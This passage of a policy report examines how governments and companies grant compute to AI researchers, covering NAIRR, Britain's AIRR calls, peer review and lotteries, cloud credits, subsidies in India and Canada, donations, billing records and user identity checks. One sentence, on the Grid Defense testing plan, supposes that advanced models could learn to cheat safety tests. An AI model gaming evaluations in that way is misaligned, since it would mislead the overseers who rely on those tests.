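Safety research fits NAIRR's criteria fairly well, although it no longer has its own focus area, as it did in May 2024. By September 2025 there were six areas, and the closest one covered AI methods that "enable scientific discovery and improve AI interpretability, security and trust". A strict reviewer could take this to require both scientific discovery and improvements in interpretability, security and trust. But the presenters' examples of suitable projects include benchmarking existing models for capabilities, security and trust, so researchers can propose to test a model without presenting the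 work as something else.

Two of NAIRR's other rules matter more for safety research than for most subjects. Researchers must make their results public, which could be a problem for a team that discovers how to get dangerous information out of a model. And companies that contribute resources, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have representatives on the matching committee. A researcher who wants to expose faults in one of these companies' models may not want its staff to see the plan. Dahan and colleagues note that applicants who request only government-funded resources can ask NAIRR to hide their proposals from non-government partners. That option isn't open to a team that needs access to the company's own model through NAIRR.

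The wait also seems to have grown. In May 2024, researchers who applied by the 15th could expect a decision by the end of the month, according to the University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024). Later programme guidance moved this to the end of the following month, and by September 2025 notification could take three months, though that figure may include matching as well as review. A researcher who wants to examine a newly released model could therefore wait about three months for machine time.

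### The UK's 2026 open access call

Competitive calls ask more of applicants and have more to give. The UK's AI open access call ran until 17 July 2026, with the earliest projects due to start on 24 August. With requests of 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU hours allowed, the UK government's budget of up to 8 million could support very different numbers of projects:

- at the smallest size, 8,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 160 projects
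- at the largest size, 8,000,000 ÷ 1,400,000 = 5.7, so five projects, with 1 million hours left over

An EU competition concentrated its hours even more. CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* reports that four start-ups shared 8 million GPU hours on LUMI and Leonardo, an average of 2 million per start-up, and €1 million in cash.

Reviewers for the British call judged proposals on four criteria: fit with the priority areas and credible results; ambition, novelty or an opportunity that depends on AIRR; previous use of GPUs and evidence that the research can't progress without more of them; and ethics. In the smaller Innovator call, which closed in January, reviewers had to judge whether the compute requested was "appropriate and justified". The 2026 call dropped that question, although its largest award was more than nine times the size of Innovator's. Reviewers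 could still mark down a team that hadn't shown why it needed to scale up, but they weren't required to check whether a request for 1.4 million hours should have been for 700,000, so an inflated request had a better chance of getting through than at NAIRR.

The criterion on previous GPU use favours people who have already had access. The UK government went further in its June 2025 call, which looked for organisations whose progress was "limited by scale of compute, not expertise". There is a good case for the criterion, because a novice team can waste much of a large award, and a few months on Gateway give it experience and evidence. Innovator was less strict. Newcomers could win an award, but UKRI treated their first month as a trial and held back the full amount until they had shown that the work was feasible. The open access call has no equivalent in its published rules, so a strong newcomer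 depends on reviewers' goodwill.

This criterion would suit safety researchers who train models in order to study them, because they will have the record of GPU use that reviewers want. Someone who has tested commercial models through a company's online service may have years of relevant experience but little GPU use to report. The call also requires academic project leads to be lecturers or hold an equally senior post.

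### Rivals as reviewers

UKRI used distributed peer review for the open access call, in which applicants assess each other's proposals, instead of recruiting a panel. Each applicant received up to five proposals, with requests of varying sizes, and had three to four weeks to rate them from one to five stars. The government's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* recommends at least 250 words of comments for each proposal. Applicants who missed the deadline were automatically disqualified.

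Reviewers whose own applications are competing for the same hours could sabotage a rival proposal by rating it dishonestly. Suppose five reviewers each give a proposal four stars, and then one of them lowers the rating to one star. The average falls from 4.0 to 3.4, which might well drop the proposal into a lower tier and improve the dishonest reviewer's chance of getting the hours.

UKRI removed most of this incentive by dividing applicants into pools. Reviewers score proposals from a different pool, and each pool has its own budget, so marking down a proposal frees no hours for the reviewer. UKRI's *Distributed Peer Review* (2025), the rules for the Innovator call, also stopped applicants from the same institution reviewing each other, and UKRI can reject applicants who give low scores without reasons. Applicants could still gain from tactical scoring if those in different pools traded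 favours.

Careless reviewing is harder to deter. Applicants have to do enough work to avoid rejection, but a thorough review brings no more reward than an adequate one. UKRI also bans them from using generative AI for reviews, to protect confidentiality, though it lets Gateway's applicants use it to write their proposals.

Some funders protect applicants from a single extreme score. A call in Staatscourant (2025), the Dutch government gazette, drops the highest and lowest rating for each criterion before calculating the result. In the example above, that would restore the average to 4.0. But it would also discard the one-star rating if it came from the only reviewer who had noticed that the experiment couldn't work. UKRI's guidance doesn't explain how stars are converted into tiers, so applicants can't tell how much one unusual rating matters.

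For a safety proposal, the reviewers' knowledge may matter more than their honesty. UKRI told Innovator applicants that it wouldn't match reviewers to proposals by expertise, and that their expertise would reflect the pool of applicants. The 2026 call attracted people by naming fusion, materials, medicine, biology, quantum technology and AI for discovery. Suppose that one applicant in ten knows enough about interpretability to judge a proposal on it. The chance that none of five randomly chosen reviewers does is:

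0.9⁵ = 0.59, or 59 per cent

Such reviewers might be impressed by a clear explanation, or might give two stars to any proposal that won't lead to a new drug or material. A proposal that describes how to get a model to behave dangerously would also go to several strangers, some of whom work at companies. UKRI requires reviewers to keep proposals confidential and destroy their copies, but a cautious team would probably still leave out the details that a good reviewer would want.

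UKRI is more enthusiastic about distributed review than the evidence supports. UKRI (2025) cites "positive results" from the European Southern Observatory, which uses the method to award telescope time, and from the Volkswagen Foundation's Open Up scheme, but gives no figures. It adds that the Dutch Research Council is trying the method. UKRI's Metascience Unit, which studies ways of funding research, used it for a set of AI fellowships. AHRC (2026), the UK's arts and humanities funder, plans to use it at the outline stage of its large grants. The Metascience Unit will then evaluate the process and ask applicants for feedback.

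Applicants' feedback can show whether they found the system fair and how long it took them. It is a weak test of whether the best projects won, especially because winners tend to think better of a competition than losers do. A stronger trial would send the same proposals to the applicants and to two separate expert panels. If the applicants' choices agreed with each panel's about as often as the panels agreed with each other, then letting applicants choose, which is the cheaper method, would have lost little.

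The claim that having applicants review each other's proposals saves time is easier to believe. The open access call allowed 38 days between its deadline and the first possible start, while EuroHPC takes four months to review its Regular applications. But applicants now do much of the work. If 100 applicants each review five proposals, they write 500 reviews. In the rules for a pilot on explainable AI, UKRI (2026) acknowledges the burden on early-career and part-time researchers and lets other members of an applicant's team do the reviewing. There is no mention of this option in AIRR's guidance. Safety-related work may also be reviewed more fairly in that pilot, because the people judging a proposal to explain a model's decisions will have applied with similar proposals themselves.

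### Drawing lots within a tier

After the reviews, UKRI puts each proposal in one of three tiers. Top-tier proposals get machine time first, and if there aren't enough hours for all of them, UKRI chooses among them by partial lottery. Any remaining hours go to the middle tier, also by partial lottery. Proposals in the bottom tier get nothing. The team from UKRI and BIST makes the final decision.

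Take an invented pool with a budget of 4 million GPU hours, half of the total. Its top-tier projects need 3.2 million, which leaves 800,000. Ten middle-tier projects have each asked for 200,000:

- requested: 10 × 200,000 = 2,000,000 GPU hours
- available: 4,000,000 − 3,200,000 = 800,000 GPU hours
- awards: 800,000 ÷ 200,000 = 4 projects

UKRI would draw four of the ten proposals, so each has a 40 per cent chance of being chosen. If two of them are safety projects, the chance that both lose is 6/10 × 5/9, or one in three. If both lose, a count of awards would include no safety research, even though reviewers had rated both proposals good enough to fund.

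The argument for drawing lots is that review scores are imprecise. Suppose reviewers' ratings of the same proposal have a standard deviation of about one star. The average of five ratings then has a standard error of 1/√5, or 0.45 stars, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.63. A proposal with 3.8 stars can't reliably be called better than one with 3.4. If UKRI funded the first and rejected the second, the outcome would still depend largely on the luck of which five people reviewed each one. A lottery makes the luck explicit and gives an unusual proposal the same chance as a conventional one with similar scores.

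The lottery doesn't remove bias from the scores. If reviewers mark safety proposals down as off-topic, those proposals may never reach the middle tier, where the lottery applies. The boundaries between tiers also matter a great deal. In the invented pool, a project just above the middle tier is certain to get its hours, while one at the top of that tier has a 40 per cent chance.

Separate budgets for each pool add another kind of luck. Imagine that the other pool also has 4 million hours but its top tier needs only 1 million. Its ten middle-tier projects, asking for the same 200,000 hours each, would all win, with 1 million hours left over. Two equally good proposals could therefore have chances of 40 and 100 per cent, depending on their pool. UKRI could fix this by moving unused hours between pools, but reviewers' scores might then affect the hours available to their own pool, which would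 weaken the protection against sabotage. Splitting the budget also reduces the number of very large awards the call can support. Each pool of 4 million has room for two requests of 1.4 million, making four in total, while a single budget of 8 million would have room for five.

The size of a request also affects its chance of success. Suppose that one of the ten middle-tier projects wants 600,000 hours and that UKRI goes down a randomly ordered list, skipping any project that no longer fits. The large project wins only if it comes first or second, a 20 per cent chance. Each of the others has a chance of about 38 per cent. Under this rule, inflating a request would be a mistake for anyone who expected to be in the middle tier. Asking for too much would be safer if UKRI offered part-awards. The published guidance doesn't specify whether it does, so applicants had to choose their numbers without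 knowing.

UKRI's guidance cites no trial of partial randomisation, but AIRR could run one cheaply. Within a tier, projects win or lose by chance alone, so comparing what winners and losers achieve over the next two years would show how much difference the compute made. One pool with four winners is far too small for this, but Gateway makes awards every fortnight and would soon provide more cases. Because newcomers get priority in Gateway's top tier, the analysis would have to compare them only with other newcomers.

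### Rejected proposals as evidence

That comparison would need records of unsuccessful applicants, which outsiders rarely see. NAIRR publishes the investigator, title, abstract and resources of each project it supports. AIRR's portal holds the applications, ratings and comments for both successful and unsuccessful projects. The government's page on the open access call, updated on 28 September, gives no results.

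If a list of 40 awards includes three safety projects, perhaps only three safety teams applied, or perhaps 30 did and reviewers put most of them in the bottom tier or they lost in the draw. A funder would find and train more researchers if few teams had applied, change the criteria or the reviewers if scores were low, and add hours if teams had lost in the draw. UKRI could show which of these happened, without naming anyone, by publishing the number of proposals and the hours requested in each tier, broken down by subject.

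## Granting commercial cloud and reserved capacity

A government whose supercomputers are full, or that never built any, can give researchers time on company-owned machines. Teams still apply for and win awards, but the company runs, measures and bills for the jobs. The arrangements differ in who loses money when the GPUs sit idle.

| Arrangement | How it works | Who bears the cost of idle time | Who holds the usage log |
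|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud credits | A team gets a prepaid sum to spend with a provider | The provider, unless the team spends its credits on a reservation | The provider |
| Subsidised hourly rate | The user pays a low price and the government covers the rest | The provider, if the government pays only for hours used | The provider |
| Reimbursement | A firm buys compute and claims back part of the cost | The provider, or the firm and the government together if the firm has reserved machines | The provider, with the firm's claims going to the government |
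| Donated capacity | A company gives hours or credits | The donor | The donor, or the provider it buys from |
| Reserved capacity | A public body or a middleman contracts for GPUs for a set period | Whoever signed the contract | The provider, and any middleman that shares out the hours |

Credits can also go to waste without any machine standing idle. If a government has paid for £400,000 of credits and the team spends only £300,000 before they expire, the provider keeps the other £100,000 unless the contract allows a refund.

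### The UK cloud pilot

Britain tested cloud credits in the summer of 2026. The government's *Cloud access call* (2026) opened on 17 July, the day the open access call for supercomputer time closed, and ran for one week. It offered small and medium-sized businesses up to £400,000 of credits each and aimed to select about 20 projects, so the pilot could cost up to about £8 million. Only companies registered in the UK could apply, so a start-up that sells safety tests was eligible but a university group or a charity doing the same tests wasn't.

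A week is very little time to plan a large AI project, so the window favoured firms that already had a plan. Applicants did get a quick answer, though. BIST expected to bring projects on board in August, at most 38 days after the deadline, whereas applicants to the open access call had to wait at least 38 days.

Officials first checked eligibility, then whether the firm had answered every question about its market sector and economic data. They scored the applications that passed on four categories:

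- national benefit, meaning the UK's strategic position
- impact, such as a breakthrough in AI research
- additionality, or what difference the government's support would make
- deliverability, including whether the project and its team were ready

The final selection was to follow the scores while covering a range of sectors, firm sizes and project aims. Including a range of aims could help a safety company, since few of its competitors would share its aim.

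If too many firms applied, officials would filter applications on national benefit and deliverability alone, then put the firms that passed into a ballot. If 100 firms passed, each would have a 20 per cent chance. A ballot is fast and hard to rig, but this one drops additionality when it matters most. A firm that could easily have bought its own compute would have the same chance as one that couldn't start without help. Firms not drawn would go on a reserve list for any future round. The government's page, which it updated on 28 September, doesn't list any winners or show whether officials needed the ballot.

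BIST tells applicants the result. The Hartree Centre, a publicly funded computing centre that works with industry, hands out the credits and lends software engineers to projects that need them. Applicants had to name a preferred cloud provider on the form, but they got fuller information about the available providers and services only after they had won.

In the pilot, BIST collects the sector and economic data for "auditing and compute management purposes", while outside evaluators gather information about progress and results. The evaluators survey and interview both successful and unsuccessful applicants, then aggregate and anonymise the answers before passing them to BIST, unless a firm explicitly permits otherwise. Firms can withdraw from the evaluation at any time.

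Anonymity makes a start-up more likely to admit that its project failed, because the department that paid for it won't see the start-up's name. But it also makes individual projects hard to follow. BIST knows what each winner proposed, the provider knows what the winner ran, and the evaluators know what came of it. If two of the 20 projects were about safety, BIST might receive only averages dominated by the other 18. It might not be able to identify the two from the sector question either, because safety isn't an ordinary market sector, and a firm that tests medical chatbots could reasonably put itself under health or software.

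Including the losers is a strength of the evaluation. If officials did hold the ballot, BIST could compare the losers with the winners, as UKRI could after Gateway's draws. But it will be hard to get answers from firms that received nothing.

### What £400,000 buys

Supercomputer awards are in GPU hours and cloud awards are in money, so comparing them requires a price. Lambda's *AI cloud pricing*, as it stood on 1 June 2026, lists Nvidia H100s for customers who reserve a cluster for between two weeks and a year. At an assumed rate of $1.35 to the pound, £400,000 is $540,000, which would buy the following before sales tax:

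| Size of cluster | Price per GPU hour | GPU hours for $540,000 | How long the money lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | $6.16 | 87,662 | 228 days |
| 64 H100s | $5.85 | 92,308 | 60 days |
| 256 H100s | $5.54 | 97,473 | 16 days |

These estimates are rough, because Lambda may not be one of the pilot's approved providers and the government may have negotiated a discount. By these estimates, a maximum award is about nine times the size of a Gateway award and within the range UKRI offered in its Innovator call. Twenty such awards would total 1.75 to 1.95 million GPU hours, close to Innovator's total budget of 2 million, though storage and other services would use up some of the credit.

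The firm may also have to contribute its own money. BIST intended to use the same streamlined subsidy route as for other AIRR awards. If the 70 per cent limit for a small firm's research applied, a £400,000 award would require eligible costs of at least £571,429, and the firm would have to pay the remaining £171,429.

A reservation is only cheap if the team keeps the machines busy. The price of each hour that the team uses is the price of the reservation divided by the fraction of it used:

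cost per hour used = reserved price ÷ utilisation

Suppose a team spends its whole award on reserving 256 H100s and uses them 60 per cent of the time, because its data arrive late and two training runs crash. It gets 58,484 useful hours from the 97,473 it paid for, at $5.54 ÷ 0.6 = $9.23 each. If it could have rented the same chips with no commitment at $8 an hour (an invented price), the same money would have bought 67,500 hours, all of them useful. Reserving is cheaper per useful hour only if the team uses more than 5.54 ÷ 8, or 69 per cent, of the hours it reserves.

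That threshold assumes the flexible machines are available when the team needs them. Cloud companies don't promise this without a reservation, and a safety team that needs 256 GPUs in the week a new model comes out can't wait for other customers to finish. It might sensibly reserve them and pay more per useful hour. AISI also accepts idle time in exchange for availability when it leaves part of its supercomputer share free, but idle time in the cloud appears on an invoice, so it is easier to criticise.

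### Subsidised use in India and refunds in Canada

The Indian Express' *India’s GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end* reported in February 2026 that India's government, through its national AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, subsidises the use of GPUs that private companies have installed but doesn't fund their purchase. Singh's *India's AI compute race* put the discounted rate at around ₹65 per GPU hour in June. At a rounded 90 rupees to the dollar, that is 72 cents, roughly an eighth of Lambda's price for a small H100 cluster. The comparison is loose because ₹65 is a general figure, not an H100 price.

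Start-ups, small businesses, researchers, universities and government agencies can apply through the IndiaAI Compute Portal, and larger requests get extra review. Paying for each hour gives users a reason not to waste it, which they lack when time on a national supercomputer is free. But even a low price can exclude an unfunded researcher. A 10,000-hour job, the size of a free Gateway award in Britain, would cost about ₹650,000.

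The private provider appears to bear the cost of idle machines, because the state owes nothing for a GPU that nobody books. Chowdhary, in *AI infra is capital-intensive and complex*, interviewed the head of Yotta Data Services, who said the government buys compute from his company "on a usage basis" and allocates it to start-ups and institutions. Yotta has an interest in how people see the scheme, but his description fits the government's account.

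Such a scheme can make capacity look larger than it is. Officials and the press give a figure of 38,000 GPUs. Yotta's head said that his company operated about 10,000 and supplied roughly three-quarters of the GPUs deployed under the Mission. Even if every one of Yotta's GPUs served the Mission, the total deployed would be:

10,000 ÷ 0.75 = about 13,300 GPUs

That is around a third of 38,000. The most likely explanation is that the larger number counts GPUs that companies have offered and the smaller one counts those in use for the Mission, though Yotta's figures may be imprecise. Either way, multiplying 38,000 by the hours in a year does not give a reliable estimate of subsidised compute. If Yotta's share is right, one company also holds most of the usage logs.

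Safety has come up in the Indian debate over who should get priority. Singh quotes Omprakash Subbarao, head of the Indian Institute of Science's research and development arm, proposing that researchers in safety and multilingual language processing receive a basic allocation with very little paperwork. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY would concentrate the subsidised GPUs on a few strong players, because the largest models depend heavily on scale. Subbarao's proposal would suit most safety researchers better, since a small guaranteed amount would let them run tests without having to outcompete companies for GPUs.

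Canada's AI Compute Access Fund, worth up to C$300 million, refunds part of what companies spend on cloud computing after they have paid. The refund is two-thirds of eligible costs for computing in Canada and half for computing abroad, according to the *Program Guide* (2025) from ISED, the federal department for innovation and industry. From 1 April 2027, the fund will refund nothing for computing abroad. An American cloud company counts as Canadian if it has a registered Canadian entity and keeps the infrastructure and data in Canada.

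Applicants must be for-profit companies with fewer than 500 staff and either revenue or at least a first large round of venture capital. A non-profit safety group could take part only in a consortium led by a company. A project's compute can cost between C$100,000 and C$5 million. The fund also pays for inference (running a finished model for customers), so some of this public compute supports everyday business rather than research.

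The refund splits the cost of idle time between the government and the company. If a company reserves C$900,000 of computing in Canada and uses 60 per cent of it, the idle part costs C$360,000. The government would refund C$240,000 of that, and the company would bear the remaining C$120,000. An official might refuse to refund idle time because costs have to be necessary for the project, but the guide treats payments under a service contract as eligible and sets no minimum level of use.

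ISED gets better financial records than most funders of compute. Companies can normally claim up to four times a year, and only for bills they have already paid. They must identify where they incurred the costs, because the refund depends on it, and report annually on spending and technical progress. These records show what each company bought, but not what the work was for unless the company chose to describe it.

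The scheme has been slow. The call closed on 31 July 2025, and ISED aimed to decide within 60 to 90 business days, or by December at the latest. BetaKit's *Feds announce $66 million for 44 businesses through AI Compute Access Fund* (2026) reported the first awards on 12 May, more than nine months after the call closed. The awards average C$1.5 million. The guide lets ISED require repayment from firms whose projects bring weaker benefits to Canada, so some of the money may be loans. The fund was still closed to new applicants in July 2026, according to ISED's *AI Compute Access Fund*.

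### Donated hours and credits

NAIRR depends on donations. Lawfare reports that Microsoft and Nvidia, for example, donate cloud credits. The National Science Foundation announced that Voltage Park, a cloud company, would give the NAIRR pilot one million GPU hours on H100s. That would keep 114 GPUs running for a year, and is about 2 per cent of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year with no downtime. At Lambda's prices, the same hours would cost between $5.5 million and $6.2 million.

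The donation may have cost Voltage Park much less than its headline value. Lending GPUs that no customer wanted that month would have cost little more than electricity and staff time, while lending hours it could have sold would have cost the full price. The announcement would be the same in either case, so a donation's headline value is a poor measure of what it cost the donor.

Donated hours can also disappear from NAIRR's catalogue before anyone uses them. ALCF warns that NAIRR may remove a partner's resources once it has committed them to projects. Suppose the pilot commits all of Voltage Park's million hours and the winning teams use 700,000. New applicants would find none left in the catalogue, and the other 300,000 would go unused unless somebody compared awards with usage and released the difference. The donor has the usage figures needed to do this but no particular reason to do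 it quickly.

AISI's Alignment Project uses donated cloud computing specifically for safety research. It funds outside researchers who study how to keep advanced AI systems under human control, and at its launch in July 2025 it offered Amazon Web Services (AWS) credits alongside cash grants. Every applicant has to propose alignment research, so nobody would need to separate safety projects from the rest afterwards. Total credits spent would measure safety compute more directly than anything NAIRR or the UK cloud pilot is likely to produce. The number of grants would be a poor substitute, because a team working on mathematical theory may need almost no compute, while a team that trains models to study them could use up its credits in weeks.

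The largest gifts are going elsewhere, to the Genesis Mission. Eleven companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to it as part of a package of science initiatives that the Trump administration presented on 8 October 2026 (The White House, *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century*, 2026). MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI, and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google. The total is three times the $800 million in partner support, including compute, that the Department of Energy (2026) had announced in July.

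The companies promised services, not cash, although FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* describes them as investing in the programme. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* points out that the fact sheet omits the delivery period, the split between agencies and the method of valuing the credits. Without these details, nobody can convert the $2.4 billion into GPU hours, even roughly. AWS was more specific about its $50 million, which it will give as credits over three years to projects that fit federal science priorities.

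### National Compute's planned donation

That total may or may not include a reported $100 million donation. International Business Times' *Trump's AI Science Push Gets $100 Million Boost* (2026) reported on 8 October that National Compute, a new company that pools capacity from several providers, planned to donate credits to the Genesis Mission. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relaying a Politico story, valued the credits at $100 million and attributed the plan to two anonymous sources. The White House declined to comment to Politico.

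MeriTalk's list of eleven companies includes AMP, with a pledge of exactly $100 million, but not National Compute. Anjney Midha co-founded National Compute and also leads AMP. He raised $1.3 billion for AMP, according to The Star's *Startup raises US$1.3bil for an AI ‘grid’* (2026). The two names may refer to one pledge, but none of the reports confirms this. The reports all describe promises, without mentioning any researcher who has received National Compute's credits.

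The plan matters for record-keeping because it puts a middleman between researchers and the machines. Sources' *The 'AI Coachella' prof's plan for the data center backlash* explains that AMP owns no data centres or GPUs. It pools capacity across clouds and meters it to research teams, an arrangement Midha compares to a student meal plan. National Compute's users would likewise pay only for what they use, or reserve capacity for bigger projects. If the middleman has reserved the machines in bulk, it pays for idle time and will charge enough to cover it. The middleman would also keep its own log of which customer used which provider, while each provider might see only one large customer. An auditor would need both sets of records to trace a project to the chips it used.

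At Lambda's price for 256 H100s, $100 million would buy about 18 million GPU hours, more than a third of Isambard-AI's yearly maximum. Most of those hours would presumably go to scientific subjects such as energy and health.

National Compute has a separate plan for safety testing called Grid Defense. Antena 3 reports that government agencies will be able to test AI models on the company's network before deciding whether the models are safe enough to use. Each agency would set its own procedure and keep it confidential, partly so that advanced models don't learn how to cheat. An AI agent would coordinate the tests and send anonymised results to researchers. The government could see the results, but the AI companies would still decide whether to release a model.

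The company is giving each public-sector user $100 in credits. At $6.16 per GPU hour, that buys about 16 GPU hours, or two hours on a server with eight H100s. That's enough to try the system out, but an agency would need other funding to examine a large model properly. If agencies did adopt Grid Defense, its log would be unusually easy to interpret because the programme is mainly for testing. However, the log wouldn't show what each test was meant to find, because the procedures are confidential.

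### What a bill records

Cloud providers measure usage to charge for it, so they usually record service, time and cost carefully. A line on a bill might list one server with eight H100s in a London data centre for 720 hours. That is 8 × 720 = 5,760 GPU hours, which would cost $35,482 at $6.16 per GPU hour. The bill would then deduct the credit. This gives a funder good evidence of whether a team spent its award.

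The bill would show the same line if the server had sat idle for half the month. Measuring how hard the chips worked would require telemetry. The bill also doesn't show which model the team trained, why the team trained it, or whether the run crashed.

Converting money back into hours also causes errors. $10,000 buys 1,623 GPU hours at $6.16 an hour and 1,805 at $5.54, and a team with a large private discount might get 3,000. Adding up the value of credits across providers therefore gives total spending, but the computing behind it could vary by a factor of two.

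Credits for access to a company's finished model are harder still to measure in GPU hours. The customer pays by the token, and the company decides which chips to use and how many customers share them. The bill doesn't list GPU hours, and the customer can't work them out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could deliver part of their Genesis pledges as such credits. A donor to safety research could also give them, since many safety tests consist of asking a commercial model thousands of questions. A total of safety compute that counted only GPU hours would omit these tests.

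A team may also mix the funded project with other work. AWS will apply its Genesis credits to contracts that agencies and their partners already have, and a start-up in the UK pilot may already be a customer of the provider it chooses. Unless the funded work has its own account, the credits could pay for the company's website. Even with a separate account, the credits can free money for other work. If a start-up has already set aside £250,000 for a safety study and then wins credits for it, it can spend that £250,000 on building its commercial product. The bill would correctly show £250,000 of safety work, although the award had added none. The pilot's additionality score was meant to catch such cases, but it couldn't if the ballot replaced it.

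Funders could fix part of this cheaply. Most large cloud providers let customers label each machine they rent, and then break down the bill by label. BIST could require a separate account for each award and a short list of labels, such as training, evaluation and safety testing. The Hartree Centre could then add up the hours under each label every month. But the team would apply the labels itself, so a company that wanted to look responsible could label ordinary quality checks as safety testing, and only someone who looked at the work itself would notice.

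## Checking who the applicants and users are

If a label on a cloud bill looks wrong, an auditor has to find out who could have run the job. Funders and operators collect that information when they check applicants and users. They make four separate checks, which are easy to confuse because much of the paperwork goes into one application. The table shows the checks for Britain's 2026 open access call.

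| Check | Document | Who decides | Record left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility: may this organisation apply? | Details of the organisation and project lead | UKRI | The application |
| Identity: is this the person the project lead invited? | A login from the person's employer, or an account that the host creates | The employer and the host university | Login records and the project's membership list |
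| Research security: could the work or the partners create a security or export-control problem? | Answers on trusted research, and any due diligence assessment | UKRI and the host, relying on the applicant's institution | The answers and any approval |
| Subsidy: is free compute for this organisation lawful? | Project costs and subsidy history | UKRI | The offer letter, with a subsidy notice if one applies |

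An applicant can pass one of these checks and fail another. A genuine British company with honest staff may have a foreign government as its main shareholder, and even a harmless project there could exceed the subsidy limits.

### Which organisations may apply

UKRI checks eligibility before any reviewer sees a proposal. For the open access call, the UK government wants a project lead whose contract outlasts the project, or who has another "substantial relationship" with the organisation. Under the *Cloud access call*, a firm needed a registration number from Companies House, the company registry. Officials can verify the number quickly, but it shows only that the company exists. Sovereign AI looks for substantive AI research and development in the UK, which is harder to fake and takes longer to check.

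EuroHPC JU opens its AI science call to organisations established in EU member states and in countries associated with Horizon 2020, the EU's previous research programme. Eligibility depends on where the organisation is established rather than on the researcher's nationality, so a Brazilian at a laboratory in Lisbon could apply through the laboratory. The list of eligible countries includes the UK, Israel, Tunisia and Türkiye, but it applies only to supercomputers acquired before 2020, so applicants for a newer machine have to check the terms of that machine's call.

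The NAIRR Pilot opened its first call to US-based researchers and educators of any nationality. But some of its machines are in federal facilities that restrict who may enter or log in, so the pilot also asked applicants for the citizenship of every team member who would need an account. A foreign student at an American university could be eligible for NAIRR but unable to use the machine best suited to her project.

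### Logging in through an employer

Isambard-AI's operator doesn't want to hold passwords for thousands of researchers at other institutions. It uses federated login, in which a researcher's own university confirms who she is. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS) describes the process in BriCS's *Setup*:

1. The researcher opens the Bristol portal and chooses her university through MyAccessID, a shared login service for European research.
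2. She enters her password on her university's own page, and the university confirms her identity to the portal through MyAccessID.
3. The portal admits her only if her email address matches one on an active project.
4. She accepts the access terms and policies, and the portal stores the date and time.
5. She chooses a username for the supercomputer, which she can't change later.

MyAccessID covers only authentication and identity assurance, so the computing centre still has to decide what each person may use. This division is sensible because a university knows its staff better than a computing centre does, and a researcher who leaves the university should lose her login. But the centre also depends on each university to close accounts promptly. If a university takes three months to close a leaver's account, she may keep her access to the centre for those three months.

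People outside universities need another way to log in. BriCS sets up an account for them on an Amazon login service, which can take three working days. For Dawn, they email the service desk with their organisation's name and the address they will use, according to the University of Cambridge's *PI Dawn Access*. UKRI's *AIRR Portal* also offers an email-based login to applicants whose organisation doesn't have MyAccessID. Access to a work inbox is weaker evidence of identity than an employer's personnel file. GÉANT, the association of European research networks, lists identity verification among MyAccessID's stronger options, but these options are still being piloted.

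AISI staff use AISI's own login. If Bristol stores the source of each login with the account, it can identify AISI's users without asking what they worked on.

### Team lists before and after the award

Applicants to the open access call had to list all project members who would use the machine, but those applying to the cloud pilot only had to name the project lead. Asking for one name suited a call that was open for one week, and it meant that officials held less personal data about people whose projects might be rejected. However, it also makes the cloud projects much harder to trace.

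Suppose a start-up wins cloud credits for a safety study and six engineers use them, but the application names only the chief executive, who never logs in. Two years later, an auditor wants to know whether the study took place. If she had the engineers' names, she could look for their papers, ask them what they ran, or check whether they were also building the company's commercial product at the time. Without those names, she has to start by asking the company she is auditing who used the credits.

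The users' names may be recorded somewhere, because each user of the cloud service has to acknowledge its operating procedures. Breaking those procedures can lead to civil or criminal liability, including prison, so somebody needs evidence of who agreed to them. But BIST's guidance doesn't specify who keeps that evidence or for how long, and a provider's list of users may disappear when the company closes its account. Every winner could send the Hartree Centre a final team list before the credits expire, with almost no effort.

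Full lists go out of date as well. On Isambard-AI, only the project lead can add people after the award, and BriCS won't do it for them. BriCS approves most additions automatically, and staff review a small number, usually within 72 hours. It doesn't explain what triggers a review. On Dawn, co-investigators could also invite people. Whoever sends the invitation has to choose the person's role and use a university or work email address.

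If an application names four people and the lead adds five more during the year, the original form covers four of the nine who had access. The host's portal lists the current members, but an auditor needs to know who was a member on the day a particular job ran. Cambridge's portal keeps an audit log of logins, role changes and changes to resources, which makes this possible. UKRI could get the same information from both hosts by asking, when each project ends, for a list of the dates each member joined and left.

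At Cambridge, a principal investigator who invites someone also confirms that she has done the necessary due diligence on them and accepts responsibility for what they do. ACCESS, the American academic scheme, likewise requires principal investigators to attest that each username belongs to the intended person. A professor can check these things well for a doctoral student she sees every day, but for a collaborator she has met only on video calls, her confirmation may rest on little more than what he has told her about himself.

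### The 2020 intrusions

A valid login doesn't prove that the account's owner is the person using it. In May 2020 the operators of ARCHER, then Britain's national supercomputer, closed it to users after finding that intruders had exploited its login nodes. Centres in Germany and Switzerland also blocked user access that month. The security team of EGI, a federation of European computing centres, reported that attackers were moving from site to site with stolen SSH credentials, the keys or passwords that open a remote session. The attackers used some of the machines to mine Monero, a cryptocurrency. The accounts belonged to real researchers, so the login records would have looked normal until somebody noticed what jobs were running or where the logins came from.

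Hosts have since made stolen credentials less useful. Cambridge requires a one-time code from a phone as well as a password. Bristol gives users a temporary certificate for SSH after they log in through their employer, so a thief can't rely on an old key left on a laptop. Under BriCS's *Acceptable Use Policy*, each person gets a separate user ID for each project and must not share it. These measures don't prevent a user from logging in and then letting a colleague use the session.

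The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* make the user's institution responsible for all activity under its accounts, whether or not it authorised that activity. This settles who pays for damage but not who did the work. If a thief ran mining jobs on eight GPUs for eight hours a night over 30 nights, he would use:

8 × 8 × 30 = 1,920 GPU hours

That is nearly a fifth of a Gateway award. If the stolen account belonged to a safety project, anyone adding up hours by project would count the mining as safety research.

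### Research security and export control

"Trusted research" is the British term for protecting international collaborations from theft, interference and misuse. UKRI's form for the open access call has a trusted research section, which reviewers don't score. UKRI also expects award holders to carry out due diligence on British and foreign collaborators. The joint UKRI and BIST team makes the final decision, but the published guidance doesn't specify who reads the answers on the form or which answers would stop an award.

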